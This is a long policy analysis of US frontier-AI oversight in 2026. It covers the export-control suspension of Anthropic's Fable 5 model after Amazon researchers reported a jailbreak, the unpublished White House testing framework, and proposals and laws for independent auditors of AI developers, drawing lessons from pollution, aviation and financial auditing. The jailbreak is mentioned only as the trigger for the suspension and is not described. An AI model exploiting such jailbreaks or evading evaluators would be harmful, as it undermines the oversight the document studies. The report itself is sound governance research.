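Amazon's role in prompting the directive is only partly established. Anthropic confirms that the directive followed an Amazon report. According to GeekWire, the Wall Street Journal reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had spoken to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and others about his researchers' findings. Amazon said only that governments often ask its advice about security risks. A source told Politico that the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model. If so, the government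 may have approached Amazon first.

Amazon develops models that compete with Anthropic's, which gives it a possible motive to damage the company. But it has also invested $13 billion in Anthropic and plans to invest up to $20 billion more, so the shutdown was bad for Amazon too. Its motive matters less than whether anyone checked its evidence before acting on it.

Jeffrey Kessler, head of the Commerce bureau in charge of export controls, faced this question at a House hearing in July. He would neither confirm nor deny the Journal's report. He said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model". When members asked whether his own bureau had done that analysis, he pointed to CAISI (S&P Global, 2026). He also confirmed that other departments had not formally reviewed the directive. The State, Defense and Energy departments review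 ordinary export licence applications, but Commerce does not need their agreement to impose a new licence requirement on a single company.

### An untested legal power

Commerce used an "is-informed" letter, which privately notifies one company that it needs a licence for a particular kind of export. The department has often sent such letters to restrict sales of semiconductors and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security. But the letter to Anthropic also cited the department's power over emerging technologies, which an export control expert told Reuters the department had never used before.

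Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds the letter's legal basis uncertain. The letter relied on a regulation about military-intelligence uses by a defined group of countries, yet it restricted access for all foreign nationals and did not explain which military uses the models made possible. Access to a chatbot also may not be an export at all. Under the regulations, showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as exporting it to that person's country, but a Fable user sees only answers, while the weights and code stay with Anthropic.

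Commerce could reply that a foreign laboratory can ask a model a huge number of questions and train its own model on the answers, a technique called distillation. Anthropic itself has warned that Chinese laboratories do this. According to Harvard Law Review, this argument is weak because the regulations do not treat giving a foreigner a program's object code (the form a computer runs) as an export of this kind, even though an engineer may be able to work out the source code from it.

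Anthropic could have applied for a licence or gone to court. But the Export Control Reform Act, the statute behind the letter, exempts decisions made under it from the usual law on judicial review of federal agencies, which leaves a company fewer grounds for a challenge. The model was also losing customers every day, and a court victory months later would have done little to help, so negotiation was the only quick remedy. Another company, Legion Legaltech, sued on 23 June, but Lutnick withdrew the controls a week later, which may leave the court with nothing to decide.

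### When a voluntary scheme has a threat behind it

An administration official told Axios that any model at least as capable as Mythos would need to go through the government before release. A person familiar with the matter called this "a de-facto licensing regime". At the July hearing, Representative Ami Bera asked how the government could get the next developer to come forward voluntarily. Kessler answered that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they don't follow the route in the executive order.

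Kessler's answer does not change the text of the order, which still requires nothing. But a developer considering skipping the tests now has to consider that it might receive a letter like the one sent to Anthropic. That letter can have this effect even if officials never send another. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that OpenAI, for instance, was asked in June to limit its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners.

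Members of both parties criticized this approach at the hearing. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that the government increasingly makes major policy through private letters to individual companies rather than public rules that apply to everyone. Keith Self, a Republican, asked whether Congress should examine the bureau's policies instead of paying for more enforcement. Kessler said he expected more rules on frontier releases but did not think more regulation "equates to more national security".

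### The unpublished framework

The administration finished the voluntary framework by its deadline of 1 August. Two days later a White House official confirmed this to CBS News but did not describe its contents. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the White House would not disclose who had seen the document or when companies would begin using it.

The executive order outlines the scheme but does not include a procedure for models that don't meet officials' expectations, criteria for choosing trusted partners, or a way to challenge a designation. If the framework covers these points, the public can't read them. It is also unclear which models the framework covers and whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments (Conner, 2026, *The Many Open Questions*).

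Some companies know more about the framework than others. The White House previewed it in August to a selected group of technology companies, and generally left out smaller firms and developers of open-source models. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) describes a letter in which more than 25 organizations on the left and right asked for the framework to be published. The organizations argued that secrecy strengthens the biggest laboratories while everyone else has to guess at the rules. A large developer that has read the framework can design its tests and launch schedule to fit it, while a small one may learn what officials expect only after it has announced a release.

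Hale (2026), in *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*, reported on 3 September that Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, had sued federal agencies for information about the scheme. The two sides reached an agreement later that month. Despite the agreement, the Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House's cybersecurity office, later declined to hand over key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

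The order calls for a classified benchmark, which makes sense because a secret test is harder to game and doesn't reveal which weaknesses the NSA worries about most. But the order doesn't call for a classified framework, and the reasons for keeping the test secret don't justify hiding the procedure. The government could publish the deadlines, the criteria for trusted partners and the means of challenging a designation without revealing any test questions.

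### US testers before British ones

In September the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to UK AISI until US officials had tested them. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, relays Politico's report of the request, which a British official confirmed to Bloomberg. A senior US official said the White House wanted to secure American systems before developers shared models with partners, and expected to go first "because they're American companies".

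This fits the executive order better if the 30 days run before release to "other trusted partners" rather than before public release. If officials regard UK AISI as one of those partners, it has to wait even when public release is months away. Anthropic had already held back Mythos 5.1, which it described as available only to a set of US organizations. In June, by contrast, UK AISI had helped test Fable's safeguards before launch.

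The US government understandably wants to repair its own systems before others learn how to attack them. But UK AISI is one of the few public bodies with experience testing frontier models. If it gets a model late, it has less time to find a problem before release, and developers lose a check on the US government's conclusions.

The administration then reversed the request, the Telegraph reported on 11 October. American developers could again give UK AISI early access without coming into conflict with the White House, according to Reuters' account of the story, published in The Straits Times as *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The White House and the two companies did not immediately comment to Reuters. On 9 October, Trump's new AI task force had said that developers must report security incidents involving their models. Reuters took this as a sign that his opposition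 to binding safety requirements may be weakening.

### Speed, secrets and flexibility

The main advantage of intervening without an approval law is speed. About a day passed between Amazon's call and the shutdown. If the jailbreak had given attackers a serious new weapon, a consultation lasting weeks would have been useless.

The need to act quickly is a better reason to start a suspension than to continue one. Suppose that suspending a model costs its users and developer $50 million a day, and that leaving it online would cause $1 billion of harm a day if officials' fears are correct. Suspension is worthwhile if the chance that they are correct is above 5%. On the first evening, when little is known, officials might reasonably put the chance higher than that. If a few days of testing reduce it to 1%, each further day of suspension still costs $50 million but prevents only $10 million of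 expected harm. These figures are invented, but they suggest that an emergency power should require officials to justify the suspension again soon after it starts. The controls on Anthropic had no published deadline for doing so.

The second advantage is that the government has information developers lack. The NSA may know that a foreign service is preparing an attack, or that an important military system has an unrepaired flaw. It can't always explain this to a company, let alone to the public. In the Fable case, however, the only public evidence is a report by a private company's researchers. Officials may have known more, since Kessler mentioned the government's own assessments, but outsiders can't judge whether they did. A court or a congressional committee could examine secret evidence behind closed doors, and a statute could require them to do so within days.

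Officials can also adapt informal powers to the case, as Commerce did when it allowed selected organizations to use Mythos 5 before Fable 5 returned to the public. The first directive was much less precise. Officials were worried about a jailbreak that anyone could use, but export law let them restrict only foreigners' access, and Anthropic could comply only by shutting out everyone. A statute on AI releases could have let officials order a specific fix or suspend only the model's cybersecurity functions.

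Flexibility makes unequal treatment hard to detect. Earlier in 2026, the administration had designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk" for Pentagon contractors after the company refused to let the military use its models for all lawful purposes. Sacks denied that the directive was related to this dispute, and officials said no other model on the market was as capable as Mythos. The request to OpenAI is some evidence that officials were concerned about capability rather than about Anthropic in particular. But OpenAI received a request, while Anthropic received a letter threatening criminal and civil penalties. A published standard would let outsiders check whether this difference was justified.

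The NSA director's dual role creates a similar problem inside the voluntary framework. If the benchmark overstates a model's abilities, or misses an important one, the office that set the threshold would also have to notice the mistake. The Federation of American Scientists objects that no outside party with the necessary expertise can catch such errors. The NSA also breaks into computer systems to gather foreign intelligence, so it may have its own reasons for wanting early access to models that are good at hacking.

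The Federation of American Scientists proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, act as third-party assessors while federal agencies keep the final decision. These centres already have secure facilities and do not depend on AI developers for money. NIST would publish the criteria for trusted partners. This would be an improvement, but the assessors would not be fully independent, because the Defense Department would choose them and the NSA is part of that department. The proposal also leaves the export powers unchanged, so Commerce would not have to consult the assessors before sending another letter like the one Anthropic received.

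## What independent auditors may decide, certify or report

An outside assessor could have checked the evidence against Fable 5 before Commerce acted on it. Whether that would have changed anything depends on the power the law gives the assessor.

Suppose an auditor examines a model a week before its release and concludes that it could help an amateur shut down a town's water supply. An auditor hired to advise the developer tells its managers, who may release the model anyway. An auditor with a duty to publish its findings also informs customers, insurers and the press, who can put pressure on the company. An auditor with a duty to alert a regulator tells an official, who can stop the release if the law allows it. The auditor itself can stop the release, and so holds the decision power, only if the law forbids deployment without its certificate.

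In practice, an auditor's warning can work much like a veto if a regulator suspends every model the auditor warns about. A voluntary certificate can become a necessity if hospitals and banks refuse to buy uncertified models. In both cases, the regulator or the buyers have chosen to give the auditor's opinion that effect and can stop doing so. The EU lets private "notified bodies" certify some products before sale, but none of the American laws and bills below gives auditors that power.

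### What a frontier AI audit covers

Most outside assessments of frontier models rely on public information and publicly available products. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose something closer to a financial audit, in which outsiders see confidential material and publish conclusions that others can rely on. The auditor would check whether the company's safety and security claims are true, and would compare its practices with its own policies, the law and industry best practice. The auditor would also examine the risks of deliberate misuse, unintended model behaviour, theft of models or data, and social harms such as addiction to AI. Several contributors to the proposal work for organizations that evaluate AI models, including METR and Apollo Research, so they have a professional interest in the growth of auditing.

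The audit covers the whole company because tests of a single model can miss dangers elsewhere. For example, a model might refuse every request for help with a cyberattack while hundreds of employees can copy its weights and train the refusals away. An audit limited to OpenAI's public products would not have covered the unreleased model in the Hugging Face break-in.

Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which tell readers how much confidence to place in an audit.

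| Level | How the auditor works | Feasible now? |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Relies heavily on information from the company and mainly examines particular systems | Yes, as the best of current practice; recommended as a baseline for frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | Sees more confidential information, relies less on the company's statements and looks at risks across the company | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
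| AAL-3 | Takes fewer assumptions for granted and examines the full range of systems and procedures | Not yet |
| AAL-4 | Can rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet |

An auditor needs more access as the level and scope of the audit increase. This access can include the model's inner workings, the training process, records of how the company uses its computing power, minutes of safety decisions and interviews with staff. To protect secrets, part of the audit team could read the most sensitive documents on the company's premises under a strict confidentiality agreement. An AI system could also summarize material that is too sensitive to share, though the auditor would need a way to check the summary.

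An AAL-1 auditor may be able to repeat a test that the company reported, but it still relies partly on the company to learn whether other tests went worse. A certificate at that level therefore depends partly on the company's honesty. Making the certificate compulsory would also give the company more reason to hide a bad result, since the result could then block a launch. A regulator with the same access would have the same problem, unless it could also search the company's records or punish the company for lying.

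### Yearly audits in Illinois

Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) is the first state law to require independent safety audits of frontier models, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The governor signed it on 6 July 2026 and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the audits don't begin until 1 January 2028. They apply to companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

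The developer initiates the audit by hiring an auditor, which it must do every year. The auditor assesses the developer's internal controls and reports whether the developer has substantially complied with the law's main duties, including following its own published safety framework. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. Both can ask to see the auditor's report, but the developer may redact that version too, for instance to protect trade secrets.

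The auditor checks whether a developer has followed its own framework and does not have to decide whether any model is safe enough to release. A developer can therefore pass by following a weak framework or fail by missing a deadline in a demanding one. The auditor publishes its finding, but a bad finding does not automatically affect deployment. Enforcement falls to the state attorney general, who can sue a developer that has broken its framework for up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for a later one. The company can keep its models online during the case.

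Like California's SB 53, the law also requires developers to publish a report with each new model. A large developer must state what part outside evaluators played. It writes the report itself, however, and can meet this requirement by truthfully stating that they played none.

### A register in California and a study in Virginia

California's governor signed two bills on 9 September 2026 that regulate auditors without requiring anyone to hire one. The first, SB 813 (final text in GovBuddy's *SB 813*, 2026), gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to write criteria for designating independent verification organizations (IVOs). US bills use this name for government-licensed or government-designated private auditors of AI developers. Each IVO will have to report every year to the agency and the legislature on its own methods, funding and independence, but not on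 the companies it examines.

The second, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), requires the agency to set up a public register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From then on, only registered auditors may sell or conduct covered audits, which SB 813 defines as audits of the internal controls a company needs to comply with state law. The auditor gives its report to the company it audited. If an auditor breaks the rules, the agency can remove it from the register and refer the case to the attorney general.

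AB 1405 penalizes bad auditors, not developers whose audits have bad results. SB 813 expressly does not make an audit a condition of developing or deploying a system, so the company decides whether to commission one and how often. Neither bill requires the company to publish a bad finding or act on it. If someone later sues over harm the system caused, the court may consider that an audit took place, but the audit does not settle the case.

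CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), a record of the bill's versions, describes an early draft in which the attorney general would have designated private bodies for three years at a time, with the power to certify AI models and withdraw certificates. If a certified model injured someone, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the injured person proved otherwise. The draft would have rewarded certification without forbidding uncertified models. Legislators later removed both the certificates and the presumption.

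Virginia's HB 797, published in the General Assembly's *2026 Virginia Uncodified Acts* (2026), directs a legislative commission to study whether a framework for IVOs would be feasible and what effect it would have. The governor approved it on 8 April, and it took effect on 1 July, according to the bill tracker FastDemocracy (2026). The commission must consider existing standards, methods of evaluating safeguards, other states' practices and the cost to the state, and it has a budget of $25,000 for the study. The law creates no register, audits, disclosure duties or penalties. In *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, the Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group that supports outside audits, expects Virginia's legislators to consider a licensing bill in early 2027.

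### The FRONTIER Act

In June 2026, U.S. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act, which proposed federally licensed IVOs. The bill they introduced on 23 July, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), also proposes them. The bill, H.R. 9925, has three sponsors from each party. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) records that it was referred to two House committees the day it was introduced and lists no later action as of September.

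The bill would create two kinds of audit. It would cover only developers that have trained a model using more than 10^26 operations, and their revenue and AI spending over the previous three years would determine which audits they need.

| | Compliance audit | Independent verification |
|---|---|---|
| Who must hire the auditor | Developers with revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion | Developers with revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion |
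| What the auditor asks | Has the company followed its own safety framework? | Are the framework, the company's governance and its safeguards good enough? |
| How often | Every year | Continuously, with a report at least every six months |
| Who sees the report | The developer first; the public and officials receive a redacted copy within 30 days | The Commerce Department and the developer at the same time; the public receives a redacted copy within 30 days |
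| What follows a bad finding | Publication, and possibly a suit for breaking the framework | Recommended corrections, and an alert if catastrophe is imminent |
| When it starts | One year after the bill becomes law | One year after Commerce licenses the first IVO able to take on the work |

The compliance audit closely resembles the one in Illinois. Independent verification goes further because the IVO judges whether the developer's rules are adequate, and its report goes directly to the government. After an adverse report, the developer has 14 days to tell the IVO how it will respond. The IVO then has a week to give its opinion on whether the response is enough, and the developer must forward that opinion to Commerce. The bill does not itself require the developer to carry out the recommendations, but it does require Commerce to write rules on when corrective action is mandatory.

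Sexton objects that neither the FRONTIER Act nor the Great American AI Act requires an IVO or an official to judge whether a model should be blocked before it reaches the public. The FRONTIER Act's text supports his reading. A developer must explain in its framework how it decides whether to deploy a model, and must publish a report by the time it deploys one, but it writes both documents itself. The bill also forbids large developers to deploy a frontier model without a current disclosure statement, but that statement covers only the company's name, offices, owners and contacts, so it gives Commerce no information about whether the model is dangerous.

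Sexton also correctly describes the duty to alert the government. An IVO must refer a model to the commerce secretary within 72 hours of determining that its safeguards are inadequate in a way that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. "Catastrophic" means that a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage, and "imminent" means present or impending. The 72 hours start when the IVO makes its determination, so an IVO that is still investigating has no fixed deadline to decide. If it thinks a danger is serious but a year or two away, it would probably include it in its regular report instead.

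The secretary would make the decision and could suspend or restrict a model's development, deployment or internal use, with or without a referral. An emergency order could take effect on a preliminary judgement but would last at most 45 days. A longer order would require written findings and last 90 days, and each renewal would require new findings. The developer could demand a hearing at which the secretary would have to justify the order. The secretary could also limit an order to particular users or functions, which Commerce could not easily do with the export rules it used against Fable 5.

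The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes this as the only way any federal official could restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. This restriction might not have prevented the Fable letter, because Commerce cited the danger of foreign military use, and officials could argue that this was a different ground.

The bill would also prevent states from adding the missing judgement. It would bar them from imposing new duties on developers concerning audits of catastrophic risk, expressly including any rule that requires a certificate or approval before a model is released. Trahan's office names the Illinois law as one of the statutes this clause targets. If the bill passes, Illinois may lose its audits before or soon after they begin, although many of the same developers would still face federal audits.

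The nonprofit Fathom, which developed and promotes the independent verification model, welcomed the bill. OpenAI also supports independent verification, but without a power to block deployments. An arrangement like the FRONTIER Act's is attractive to developers because it would replace several state laws with one federal law and let them choose their release dates.

### Four releases between two audits

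A yearly audit can't serve as a gate for each release. Suppose an auditor reports on 1 January every year and the company releases new models at the end of February, May, August and November. Even if the auditor examines all four, the public will have used them for ten, seven, four and one months by the time it reports, an average of five and a half. A second report on 1 July, as the FRONTIER Act would require of the biggest developers, cuts the average to two and a half months, but every model is still in use before the auditor reports on it.

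The previous audit may have shown that the company tests its models carefully and that its managers take bad results seriously, which is a reason to trust the next decision somewhat more. But it can't show that the May model passed its tests, because that model may not have existed yet. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks as a company changes its models and software. They want each finding to list the conditions it depends on and to expire when one of them fails. They would combine a thorough yearly review of slow-changing matters, such as safety culture, with automatic monitoring and a fresh review after a major release or incident.

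The FRONTIER Act contains some of this. An IVO must report again within seven days of learning of a change that invalidates its last favourable report. Commerce can also order an extra assessment at any time, for instance after a developer substantially modifies a model, and it could use this call-in power for every important release. But the developer doesn't have to wait for the result, so the assessment would become a gate only if the Commerce secretary also suspended the model.

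### The case for giving auditors the decision

A specialized auditor can pay higher salaries than a government agency, and an auditor that works for several developers can compare their methods. *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), from the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, adds that outside assessors can reduce conflicts of interest and bring a wider range of expertise than a company's own staff. A certificate would also apply that expertise before the release, when it matters most.

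Sexton thinks private verifiers could also protect release decisions from White House interference. A president who dislikes a company can pressure the commerce secretary, but has less influence over a private auditor with several clients. The auditor would still need a government licence, which officials could threaten to revoke. Under the FRONTIER Act, an official appointed by the commerce secretary would be in charge of licensing IVOs. The protection would therefore depend on clear grounds for revocation and on courts willing to enforce them.

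The most developed version of the case is the regulatory market proposed by Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. The government decides how much risk is acceptable by setting required results, such as a maximum accident rate, and licenses private regulators that can achieve them. These regulators write the technical rules, which they can revise faster than a legislature can. Each company must choose one regulator, pay it and follow its rules. The regulators compete for clients by finding cheaper and faster ways to reach the required results, and the government withdraws the licence of any that fail.

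Governments can best judge private regulators by their results where failures are common enough to count. If two private regulators oversee delivery robots, a year of accident reports will probably show which is doing a better job. Catastrophes provide much less evidence. Suppose a careless regulator has certified 20 models, each with a 1 in 100 chance of causing a disaster. The chance of no disaster is 0.99^20, or about 82%. For a careful regulator that has certified 20 models, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance, it is about 98%. Most careless regulators would have a perfect record, and some would use it to win clients.

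The government would therefore have to judge the private regulators' methods as well as their results. The FRONTIER Act does this by requiring Commerce to approve each IVO's benchmarks and procedures before licensing it, and to revoke the licence if technology makes those methods obsolete. Judging methods takes much of the expertise that the government hoped to get from the private sector, though perhaps less than testing every model would.

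### The objections

A company that certifies frontier models would be deciding how much danger the public must accept. Under the FRONTIER Act's standard, a model's safeguards are acceptable if its expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. Suppose a model would bring benefits worth $4 billion, and the worst accident it could cause would do $1 trillion of damage. The model passes if the auditor puts the chance of that accident at 0.3%, which makes the expected damage $3 billion, but fails at 0.5%, which makes it $5 billion. Nobody can currently measure such a probability to within a fifth of a percentage point, so the auditor's attitude to risk would often decide the result. The people who bear the danger may also not be the ones who benefit, and voters can't remove an auditor who weighs their interests badly.

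Expertise is also scarcer than advocates of independent auditing assume. CDT calls it "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors intend, and finds little agreement on which risks matter most. Brundage and colleagues list expanding the auditing profession quickly without losing quality among the most urgent challenges. The FRONTIER Act's sponsors seem to share this worry. Under their bill, independent verification would start only after Commerce has licensed an IVO with spare capacity, and a yearly report would be required on whether there are enough IVOs. If the law made a certificate compulsory before an IVO had spare capacity, the shortage could delay safe models for months and would put pressure on officials to license firms that aren't ready.

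Private auditors would also find it harder than a government agency to get classified information, as Sexton points out. Security clearances would help, but the government chooses whom to clear and what to show them, which brings back some of the political influence that private auditors were supposed to avoid. The developer also usually pays the auditor and may prefer a lenient one.

These objections are mainly to giving auditors the final decision. A law could instead require an IVO's opinion before each major release, followed by a short period in which the commerce secretary could object. The FRONTIER Act already provides for licensed auditors with continuing access to the developer and for a secretary who can suspend a model, so the law would mainly need to add the opinion on each release and the waiting period. But if the developer could go ahead whenever the secretary did not object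 in time, the scheme would have the same weakness as the 1938 drug law.

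## Who appoints and pays the auditor

An auditor that depends on a developer for its next contract has a reason to soften a bad finding. But a company can also put pressure on an auditor it doesn't pay. *Outsider Oversight*, which draws lessons for AI from audits in other industries, describes auditors that struggled to get access and companies that used nondisclosure agreements to keep findings secret.

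An auditor's independence from the company it examines depends on who selects it, who pays it, who controls what it sees and publishes, and who can dismiss it or decline to renew its contract. An auditor can be independent in one of these respects but not in another. A university laboratory that tests a chatbot with a public grant doesn't rely on the developer for money, but it relies on the developer for access if the developer can close its account after a bad result. If a court appoints an inspector at the company's expense, the inspector relies on the company for payment, but the company can't replace the inspector with a more lenient one.

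### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence that these arrangements affect what auditors report comes from a two-year field experiment with factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) ran the experiment with the state's pollution regulator and reported it in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. Since 1996, plants with a high potential to pollute had been required to hire and pay an auditor each year to measure their emissions and report to the regulator.

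The system's existing safeguards required auditors to be recertified every two years, limited them to three consecutive years at the same plant, and allowed their certificates to be revoked for false reports. Yet the regulator, the auditors and the plants all told the researchers that the reports were unreliable. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost roughly 40,000. Many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

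The experiment covered all 473 plants in two industrial regions that had to have such audits. The researchers randomly assigned 233 plants to new rules and left 240 under the old ones. Each plant under the new rules had to accept an auditor the researchers chose at random. The auditor received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool, enough to cover the work and a small profit. Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the auditor's pay also depended on how closely its readings matched the engineers'. The least accurate quarter of auditors earned 35,000 rupees per audit, and the most accurate half earned 52,500.

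Under the old rules, 29% of audits falsely reported pollution within the legal limit, often just below it. The new rules cut false reports of compliance by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once, and they reported higher pollution at the plants under the new rules. The improvement therefore can't have come only from more honest firms joining the scheme.

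About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new rules. Nearly all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. This makes sense because the regulator seldom imposed its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, for small violations. The size of the reduction is less certain than the change in reporting, because it falls to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations if the researchers cap the most extreme readings, though they had reasons to think those readings were genuine.

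Duflo and colleagues tested the new rules as a package, so they can't say how much each part contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus helped, but all the auditors under the new rules became eligible for it at the same time. The experiment also lasted only two years, and over a longer period the engineers who repeated the readings might have started colluding with the auditors.

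### What carries over to AI

AI auditors face the same temptation to please the company that hires them. Certification and the three-year limit did not remove it in Gujarat while plants still chose and paid their auditors, so a register of approved AI auditors probably won't either. Honest reports changed the plants' behaviour only where a bad report could lead to a serious penalty, so an honest audit of a frontier model may change little if nobody can stop the release.

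The accuracy checks are harder to copy in AI audits. An engineer can return to a factory and measure the same pollutant in the same pipe. A second AI auditor can repeat a test if the developer has kept the exact version of the model, along with its instructions and software. The second auditor can also check whether a security control works or whether the developer has left incidents out of its records. But nobody can measure the chance of a rare catastrophe, so two auditors can agree on an estimate and still be wrong. A bonus for agreement could reward auditors for guessing what their colleagues will conclude.

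An auditor that writes fewer false reports is less likely to have one checked. Suppose a pollution auditor falsifies one reading at each of ten plants, and each reading has a 20% chance of a repeat measurement. The chance that nobody checks any of the ten is 0.8^10, or about 11%. At the same rate, an auditor that writes one false report a year about one AI developer has an 80% chance of avoiding a check. A regulator would therefore need to check a much larger share of AI audits. Because there are only a handful of frontier developers, it might be able to check the repeatable parts of every audit.

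### Boeing employees who certified for the government

The Boeing 737 MAX shows the risk of having a manufacturer's own employees certify its product. The FAA lets approved companies do some of its certification work under a scheme called Organization Designation Authorization. Boeing employees known as authorized representatives checked on the FAA's behalf whether designs met its requirements. They knew the aircraft well and saved the agency from hiring thousands of engineers. But Boeing selected and paid them, controlled their careers and could dismiss them.

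The 737 MAX had new software, MCAS, that could push the aircraft's nose down without a command from the pilots. It relied on one sensor at a time, and faulty readings set it off before the Indonesian and Ethiopian crashes. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *Final Committee Report*, little of what Boeing's representatives knew had reached the FAA. In a simulator in 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unexpected activation and found the result "catastrophic". Federal guidance assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds. Four of the representatives knew about the test, but the committee found no evidence that any of them told the FAA.

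In 2013 another representative agreed to a plan to play down MCAS as a new function, because Boeing feared extra costs, certification work and pilot training. In 2016 a representative raised concerns inside the company about repeated MCAS activations and faulty sensor data, both of which contributed to the crashes. Boeing didn't properly address the concerns, and the representative never told the FAA about them. In a Boeing survey that year, 39% of the representatives who responded said they perceived "undue pressure".

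The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure concluded that not all of these failures to inform the FAA broke its rules. The Department of Transportation inspector general's *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight* similarly found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process. But the FAA didn't fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash, and the structure of Boeing's certification unit didn't ensure that its members were independent enough. Paying reviewers from public funds doesn't fully protect them from company influence either. The committee reported that FAA managers had overruled their own technical experts at Boeing's request.

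Congress kept the scheme but changed it in December 2020. The new law bans interfering with a unit member's duties, for instance by exerting undue pressure, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification*. Supervisors who do so can face civil penalties, and FAA safety advisers now communicate with unit members throughout certification, according to AVweb's *Congress Passes “Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act”*. Under the U.S. Code's *Approval of organization designation authorization unit members*, the FAA must also approve each new member of a unit that certifies designs, starting with those selected in January 2022. These changes give the FAA a say in selection and make dismissal riskier for Boeing, which still pays the members.

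It is hard to tell how well the changes have worked. Congress also ordered an independent review by an expert panel. In its report, which the FAA published in February 2024, the panel said that employees it interviewed, including unit members, doubted that Boeing's reporting system would protect them from retaliation. The Senate Commerce Committee later cited continued reports of undue pressure. The FAA renewed Boeing's authorization in 2025 after seeing improvements "in most areas", according to AirlineGeeks' *FAA Renews Program Allowing Boeing to Carry Out Agency Tasks* (2025). On 17 July 2026 the FAA (2026) let Boeing resume issuing the final certificate for every new 737 MAX and 787, citing months of consistent production quality. That production record is good evidence about how Boeing builds its aircraft, but weaker evidence about whether an employee could safely object to a new design.

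An AI regulator short of experts might want to delegate certification to a developer's staff in the same way. It would be safer to use the staff's knowledge as evidence, give them a protected way to report problems directly to the regulator, and have someone the developer can't promote or dismiss issue the certificate.

### Financial auditing after Enron

Financial auditors work for outside firms, but this did not protect investors in Enron, an energy company that collapsed in 2001 after hiding debts and overstating its profits. In 2000, Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other work, all of which the firm could have lost by auditing Enron strictly.

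Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. It created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, a nonprofit corporation that registers auditors of listed companies, inspects their work and can fine or bar them. An auditor may no longer sell a client certain other services, such as designing its accounting systems. The partner in charge must hand the audit to a colleague after five years. Congress also made a committee of independent directors responsible for hiring the auditor, setting its pay and overseeing its work, so that the managers who prepare the accounts don't make these decisions.

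However, the company still pays, and its directors can replace the audit firm. Duflo and colleagues note that three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US stock markets, supported compulsory rotation of firms as well as partners, but Congress didn't adopt firm rotation. The oversight board's inspectors still find poor work. In 2023 its staff found that auditors lacked enough evidence for their opinions in about 46% of the audits they reviewed. Inspectors select many audits because they look risky, so the rate for all audits is probably lower.

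In *AI Auditing*, Farley and Lansang (2025) want to apply much of this model to AI, with compulsory audits by professionals who follow established standards under government oversight. The credibility of such audits depends on auditors' independence and qualifications and on quality control, but *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) observes that most proposed policies offered little guidance on these.

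Recent laws and bills have mainly copied the controls on who may be an auditor, through California's register and the FRONTIER Act's licences. New York City's rules on hiring tools come closest to the limits on consulting. They bar an auditor who helped develop or distribute the tool, works for the employer or vendor, or has a financial interest in either. Partner rotation isn't a main feature of any of these laws, and it would be difficult for a small firm with only one person able to lead an audit. The company being audited still hires the auditor in Illinois and New York City, and under the FRONTIER Act.

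### The terms on which evaluators see frontier models

No audit law requires most outside tests of unreleased frontier models, and the developer decides whom to invite and how much to reveal. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do, publishes unusually clear accounts of its terms. It does not accept payment from developers for its evaluations, though it has used free model access and computing credits from them. In April 2025, it reported on OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini after about three weeks of pre-release access. METR warned that it had worked quickly and with simple tools, so the models might be more capable than its results showed.

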